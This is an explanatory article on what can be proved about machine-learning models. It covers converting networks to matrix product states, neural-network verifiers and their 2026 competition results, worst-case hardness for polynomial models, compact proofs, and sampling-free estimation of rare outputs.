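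Retraining the voice model for ten passes over about 200 recordings raised its accuracy to 78–80%, within a few points of the original network's. The conversion from the network used only its yes-or-no answers, and Pareja Monturiol and colleagues note that anyone who can query a model could copy it this way without permission. On MNIST, they expect further training to raise accuracy to nearly 98%, but the result would be a different model rather than a copy of the network.

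The networks were tiny. The voice network had a single hidden layer of 50 units and about 25,000 parameters, and the image networks had at most about 300,000. Even the smallest medical imaging networks mentioned earlier are some 30 times larger. The conversion also runs the network many times, up to about 10 million for the voice task, which would take a lot of computation for a large model. In the voice task, increasing the bond dimension while keeping the number of samples at 50 lowered accuracy, even though a larger bond dimension should make the copy more expressive. The team attributes the drop to small errors that build up along the chain.

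### What a copy can prove about the original

All the exact calculations from earlier sections apply to the converted model, but the results are exact only for that model, not for the original network. The same limitation applies to the substitute models used to compute Shapley values. Transferring the results to the network would require a proven bound on how much the two models' outputs can differ across all relevant inputs. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues measured the differences on test samples but don't provide such a bound. Proving one would again mean solving a worst-case problem about the network.

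The guarantees do hold if an organisation uses the matrix product state and stops using the network. The network's complexity then no longer matters, because the network was only needed to produce the copy. This is reasonable if the copy is accurate enough, as it may be for the voice classifier. Conversion could also help with the training problems that hold back matrix product states, because the converted model is a good starting point for further training. In the team's tests, starting from it gave the highest and most stable accuracy on the training data, though not always on new data.

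### Why compressing single layers doesn't help

Most uses of tensor networks in large models keep the model's design and only replace individual weight matrices, usually to save memory. BERT, for example, contains matrices with 768 by 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million numbers. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues calculate that a matrix product operator with a bond dimension of 10 would store only 3,850 numbers in place of such a matrix. However, applying it would take about 19% more multiplications, and it might approximate the original matrix poorly.

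This kind of compression leaves the nonlinearities in place. After each compressed layer, the program has to write out the full output vector and apply a function such as ReLU to every entry, so the network can't be computed as one unbroken sequence of tensor contractions. The on-off patterns that make worst-case questions hard to answer therefore remain, even when the weights take up very little memory.

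The nonlinearities also allow compressed networks to stay accurate. On the voice task, networks with compressed layers came close to the originals' accuracy after retraining, while full conversion to a matrix product state often lost more accuracy.

Hamreras and colleagues argue that compressed layers could still help with interpretability. A matrix product operator is equivalent to a stack of simpler, sparse layers, and its bonds are additional places to look for features. But the paper also shows that gauge freedom makes the same operator equivalent to many different stacks, so a feature found at a bond may depend on an arbitrary choice of gauge.

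They also propose "fully tensorized" networks, in which tensor networks would represent the activation functions and normalization as well as the weights. This would address the actual obstacle, but it is still a research goal. Tensor transformers come closest to it, by replacing the nonlinearities with multiplication during training rather than compressing a finished network.

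## Is an analyzable model easier to verify than a neural network?

An analyzable model makes it easier to compute averages and check equivalence, but it rarely makes worst-case questions easier. Finding the worst case is NP-hard for hidden Markov models, matrix product states and deep polynomial models, as it is for ReLU networks. Researchers have also spent years building neural network verifiers, which now prove robustness for image classifiers more accurate than any matrix product state tested on the same photographs.

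### How neural-network verifiers work

Deciding whether a ReLU network can ever break a rule is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard, but a proposed violation can be checked quickly by running the network on it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete even with four inputs and four units per layer, as long as the network can be deep. Making the network shallow doesn't help much either. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the problem is hard even with one hidden layer whose weights are small and mostly zero. Without any nonlinearity, the problem reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, and can be solved in polynomial time.

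On real networks, verifiers often do much better than these results suggest. The usual method traps each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. Take the earlier function $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. Bounding each unit separately put $f$ between −1 and 2. But on this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is simply $x$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ stays between the lines $x-1$ and $x/2$. Therefore

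$$x-\tfrac{x}{2}\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ x-(x-1)$$

The left side is never below 0 and the right side is always 1, so the lines give the exact range without splitting into cases. When the lines don't determine the answer, the verifier picks a unit and recomputes the bounds separately for its "on" and "off" cases.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

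| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | advice to pilots follows ten rules | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | predictions nearly satisfy physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | small pixel changes don't alter the class | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | same, for one pixel up to all of them | 18 of 18 |
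| Traffic signs, binarized weights | 0.9–1.8 million | same | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same | 123 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units each, but α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds. The larger VGG16 is near the top of the size range for medical imaging networks, so size alone doesn't make those networks impossible to verify. But eighteen problems are a small sample, and some of them allow only one pixel to change.

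Architecture matters more than size for verification. The transformers in the competition were tiny, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems open. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to trust. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a false proof would probably go unnoticed here because this benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. For the binarized traffic-sign networks, the tools settled 36 cases, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no properties.

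*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a much larger language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. At a change of 0.002, the more cautious version of the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The result is strong evidence but not a proof, because the method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen after a factor of 1.5 had allowed some false certificates. Memory is another obstacle for large models, since standard tools keep all the weights and bounding lines on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale training to spread them over several.

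Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Some of these errors come from bugs and some from rounding, since the proofs assume exact arithmetic but the networks run on approximate arithmetic. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to write out a proof of every property they claim to have proved, so that a separate program could check it.

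### The price of a provable network

A network trained only for accuracy is usually hard to certify, so developers also train networks to keep their bounds tight. One such network in the competition classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. The best tensor network in the earlier comparison classified under 57% of the same dataset correctly, even with unaltered images.

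This is probably the strongest argument against replacing image classifiers with matrix product states for the sake of robustness proofs, but it isn't conclusive for larger attacks. When each pixel can change by up to 8/255, a network of the same design drops to 57.2% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 35.5% certified accuracy. Verification is also slow. Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 5% of 60,000 problems.

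### The most probable output of a chain

An algorithm can sum the probabilities of all strings in a hidden Markov model in one pass, but finding the most probable string is NP-hard. Joshua Goodman proved this in his 1998 thesis, *Parsing Inside-Out*. His proof turns a logical formula into a hidden Markov model in which a string gains probability from every clause it satisfies, so some string reaches a known probability only if the whole formula can be satisfied. Hidden Markov models are matrix product states with non-negative entries, so the hardness result applies to matrix product states too.

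A maximum is harder to compute than a sum because it can require tracking many candidates separately. Suppose the first half of a string can be A or B, which leave the chain's internal vector at (3,0) and (0,2) respectively. To compute a sum, we can add these vectors to get (3,2) and discard the originals. To compute a maximum, we have to keep both, because A is better if the rest of the chain multiplies by (1,0) and B is better if it multiplies by (0,1). The number of candidates can double at every step.

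Exact sums still bound the largest probability. In the example of the machine with an alarm sensor, the four pairs of readings have probabilities 0.322, 0.322, 0.178 and 0.178. Their squares sum to 0.271, which a contraction can calculate without listing the pairs. The largest probability can't be below 0.271, because that is the average probability of a pair drawn from the model, and it can't exceed $\sqrt{0.271}\approx0.520$.

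These limits are far apart for long strings. Higher powers bring them closer, because $\left(\sum_x p(x)^k\right)^{1/k}$ approaches the maximum as $k$ grows, but the calculation needs $k$ copies of the chain side by side. Guaranteeing the answer to within a factor of 2 for 100-bit strings takes 100 copies, which increases even a bond dimension of 2 to $2^{100}$.

In intrusion detection, a security team can calculate the probability a Born machine assigns to any value of any feature of normal traffic. But no known method is guaranteed to quickly find the harmful traffic that looks most normal, which is what an attacker wants.

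### One bilinear layer

A single bilinear layer is a rare case where the worst case has an exact and practical solution, provided that the attacker's total change is limited. Take the layer that computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$, with a positive output meaning "safe", and the input (1,0), where the output is 1. An attacker moves the input to $(1+a,\ b)$, with $a^2+b^2\le r^2$. The new output is

$$(1+a)^2-b^2=2\left(a+\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(r^2-a^2-b^2\right)+\left(\tfrac12-r^2\right)$$

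Anyone can check this identity by multiplying it out. The first term is a square, and the second can't be negative because of the limit on the attacker, so the output is at least $\tfrac12-r^2$. This is positive as long as $r$ is below $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.707$. The output is zero at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is exactly $\sqrt{1/2}$ away, so the certified radius can't be improved. A cruder bound that uses only the size of the interaction matrix would certify a radius of 0.414.

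Such an identity exists for every quadratic function and every ball (all the inputs within a fixed distance of a point). Finding it requires computing the eigenvectors of one matrix and searching over a single number. A digit classifier with ten classes requires repeating this for the difference between the predicted class's score and each of the other nine scores. The RKHS-norm certificate for kernel machines also takes little computation, but it is often far too conservative.

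The usual test for image classifiers limits the change to each pixel instead of the total change. The allowed inputs then form a box, and the problem becomes NP-hard in general because it includes the maximum-cut problem. Maximum cut asks how to divide the members of a social network into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. One can write it as maximizing a quadratic function of variables between −1 and 1. The best division is at a corner of the box, and a box for 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ corners.

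Bounds are still available. A box fits inside a ball, so the exact solution for the ball gives a valid certificate for the box. With 784 pixels and a limit of 8/255 each, the ball needs a radius of 0.88, and most of it lies outside the box. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming to matrices, usually gives a tighter bound. Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that for quadratic functions without negative eigenvalues, on a box centred at zero, this bound is at most $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times the true maximum.

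### Deeper polynomial models

Adding a second bilinear layer makes finding the largest output NP-hard, even over a ball. For example, the first layer can square each input. On a ball of radius 1, these squares are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The second layer can then add up the products of the squares for every pair of friends in a social network, counting each pair twice. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the largest possible output is $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of mutual friends. Computing this output therefore gives $k$, which is NP-hard to find.

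The identity above bounds the output by writing it as the sum of a square, a term that the attacker's limit keeps non-negative, and a constant. Sum-of-squares methods search for similar identities for polynomials of higher degree. Every identity they find is a proof that others can check, but the matrix used in the search grows very quickly with the number of layers. For 784 inputs, it has 785 rows for one bilinear layer, about 308,000 for two and about 16 billion for three. Treating every hidden value as a separate variable keeps the degree at 2 and the matrix much smaller, but usually gives a looser bound.

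One can also bound each layer in turn, as is done for neural networks. α,β-CROWN already handles many nonlinearities besides ReLU. But the bounds can grow much faster with polynomials, because the slope of a square has no limit, while a ReLU's slope is never more than 1. If a hidden value could be as large as 2, the bound after five more layers of squaring would be over 4 billion. There appear to be no published verification results for a tensor transformer of useful size, so it is unclear whether tensor transformers would be easier or harder to verify than ordinary ones in practice.

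### Which questions each model can answer

A matrix product state gives the exact average of its score, but a hospital wants to know how often the score exceeds the threshold for an alarm. The same calculation doesn't give that frequency, because a threshold function is not a polynomial. Even for a linear model with binary inputs, counting the inputs that score above a threshold is #P-hard. Exact averages do give a bound on the frequency. If the score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at most 10% of inputs can score above 3, whatever the distribution. If the scores were normally distributed, the figure would be 0.13%.

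Checking whether two polynomial models are equivalent takes little computation, even for very deep models. Two different polynomials can agree only on a tiny share of all points, so evaluating each model once at the same random point almost certainly reveals any difference. If each coordinate has $2^{128}$ possible values, two different polynomials of degree $10^{18}$ agree at a random point with a probability below $10^{-20}$. The calculation has to be exact, which is possible by keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. The test doesn't work for ReLU networks, because two different networks can be identical everywhere except in one small region. It also shows only whether two models are identical, and separately trained models almost never are. Finding out how similar they are requires a measure such as tensor similarity.

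Deep polynomial models lose the other advantages. On binary inputs, multiplication works as AND and $1-x$ as NOT, so a deep bilinear network can evaluate any logical formula. Averaging its output over all binary inputs is then equivalent to counting the formula's solutions.

In the table, "exact" means a polynomial-time method gives the answer. "Hard" means the problem is NP-hard or #P-hard in general, and "bounded" means one can calculate a proven bound, which may be loose. Averages are of the raw score over inputs with a convenient distribution. Attribution means Shapley values, except for kernel machines.

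| Model | Average | Equivalence | Attribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Hidden Markov model, matrix product state | exact | exact | exact | hard, bounded |
| Boosted trees | exact | exact | exact | hard, bounded |
| Kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel | exact | exact | exact, for training examples | bounded |
| One bilinear layer | exact | exact | exact | exact over a ball; hard, bounded over a box |
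| Deep tensor transformer, no normalisation | hard | exact, by random test | hard | hard, bounded |
| ReLU network | hard | hard | hard | hard, bounded |

Boosted trees have the same ratings as matrix product states, so a bank that already uses boosted trees could prove little more about its model by switching. The worst-case column also doesn't show how much work has gone into making verifiers practical. Dozens of researchers have tuned verifiers for ReLU networks in seven annual competitions, while almost nobody has tuned them for matrix product states.

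### What a proof has to state

A specification is simple to write for a collision-avoidance system or a limit on pixel changes, but much harder for language. A benchmark in the competition called safeNLP shows how researchers get around this. Its networks decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, or whether a medical question is of a certain kind. The procedure goes as follows:

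1. Take a sentence and generate rewordings with the same meaning, by changing letters or words or by asking a language model to paraphrase it.
2. Use a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn every version into a vector, here of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same, correct class.

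α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases. The property held in 418 and failed in 662. But a failure may occur at a point that no sentence produces, and a success doesn't cover rewordings outside the box. The network being verified has about 4,000 parameters, while Sentence-BERT, which does most of the work of reading the sentence, is not part of the proof.

Other benchmarks use a neural network to define the inputs. In one, a generative model produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that a classifier recognises all of them. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases, but each proof covers only the distortions that the generative model can produce.

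Even with an analyzable model, a property still has to be written as a formula before an exact calculation can check it. *Model Checking Matrix Product States against Linear Chain Logic* (Xu, Chen and Guan, 2026) develops a logic for doing this with matrix product states. It can state, for instance, that a quantity eventually stays within a given range as the chain gets longer. The quantities are physical ones, such as correlations between particles. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this advice is harmful" or "this plan is deceptive".

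### Can exact tools help to define features?

An analyzable model might let researchers write specifications about its internal workings instead of its outputs, such as "no circuit in this model detects whether it is being tested". This requires a definition of a circuit, and Riggs, who trained the large tensor transformers, concedes that researchers still lack one even for tensor networks. He also reports that even small language tasks remain very hard to reverse-engineer.

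He replies that tensor networks at least make the confusion easier to work on. Suppose someone proposes that a certain part of a network explains one of its behaviours. In an ordinary network, researchers would test this by comparing outputs or activations on a sample of data. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that an explanation can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still use a different algorithm from the model's. With bilinear layers, researchers can compare the two functions directly, without any data. For example, if someone explained $x_1^2-x_2^2$ as "it detects $x_1$", the similarity of 0.58 with $x_1^2$ would show that the explanation missed much of the function.

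An exact score is a real but limited advantage, because researchers can use it to reject a bad explanation but still have to come up with a good one. It also doesn't measure whether a matching explanation is simple enough for a person to use, since the model itself, offered as its own explanation, would get a perfect score. For deep models, the available measure can rate two identical functions as different, so even the rejections aren't always reliable.

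### Compact proofs

Some researchers keep the ordinary network and use their understanding of it to shorten a proof about its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small transformers that return the largest number in a list. The goal was to prove a lower bound on their accuracy over all possible lists.

The obvious way to prove how well the model performs is to run it on every list. With 64 possible numbers, that takes 16.8 million runs for lists of four and about $10^{18}$ for lists of ten. If researchers have worked out that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check the attention step for only the 4,096 pairs of numbers and bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. This proof is much shorter, but it guarantees a lower level of performance because researchers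 must assume that every omitted part does the greatest possible damage.

The project tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the bound also measures how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

All the models had one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. The team could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that covers copying. The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors". Suppose 100 small leftover terms each shift the output by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they typically add up to 1 or less, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 10. Larger models have more leftover terms in more layers, so the bound soon becomes useless. The paper suggests replacing worst-case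 proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

### Estimating averages without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, has taken that approach. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output of an ordinary feed-forward network from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

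Wu and colleagues' method follows the distribution of values through the network. If a ReLU unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a known formula gives its output a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is close to normal and the formula can be reused. But the small departures from a normal distribution build up. The method tracks them with cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the means and covariances and whose later terms are all zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate on wide networks but takes more computation.

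The experiments used networks with random weights, up to 256 units wide and 12 hidden layers deep (about 850,000 weights). The table compares the best versions of the method with random sampling, given the same amount of computation, at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger, when tracking cumulants up to the fourth |

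The team also proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The current code does less well on running time, because minor steps take up most of that time.

For safety, the most useful results are estimates of how often rare events occur, in this case an output unit's value exceeding a high threshold. About 5,700 random samples give almost no information about events rarer than 1 in 5,700. With similar computation, the new method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it outperformed every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. A developer could in principle train a model against a disaster that never occurs in the training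 data.

These are estimates, not bounds. The theory limits only the average error over randomly chosen weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be badly wrong. The inputs also have to follow a distribution with a known formula, which for now rules out data from real patients or conversations. A matrix product state has the same restriction on its inputs, but its averages are exact for any weights.

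The method's largest gap is in handling trained networks, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. When the team used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, this worked but was slightly less efficient than standard training. Wu and colleagues conjecture that analysis can match any sampling method when information about how the weights were chosen is available. For a trained network, that information is probably the record of its training, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have.
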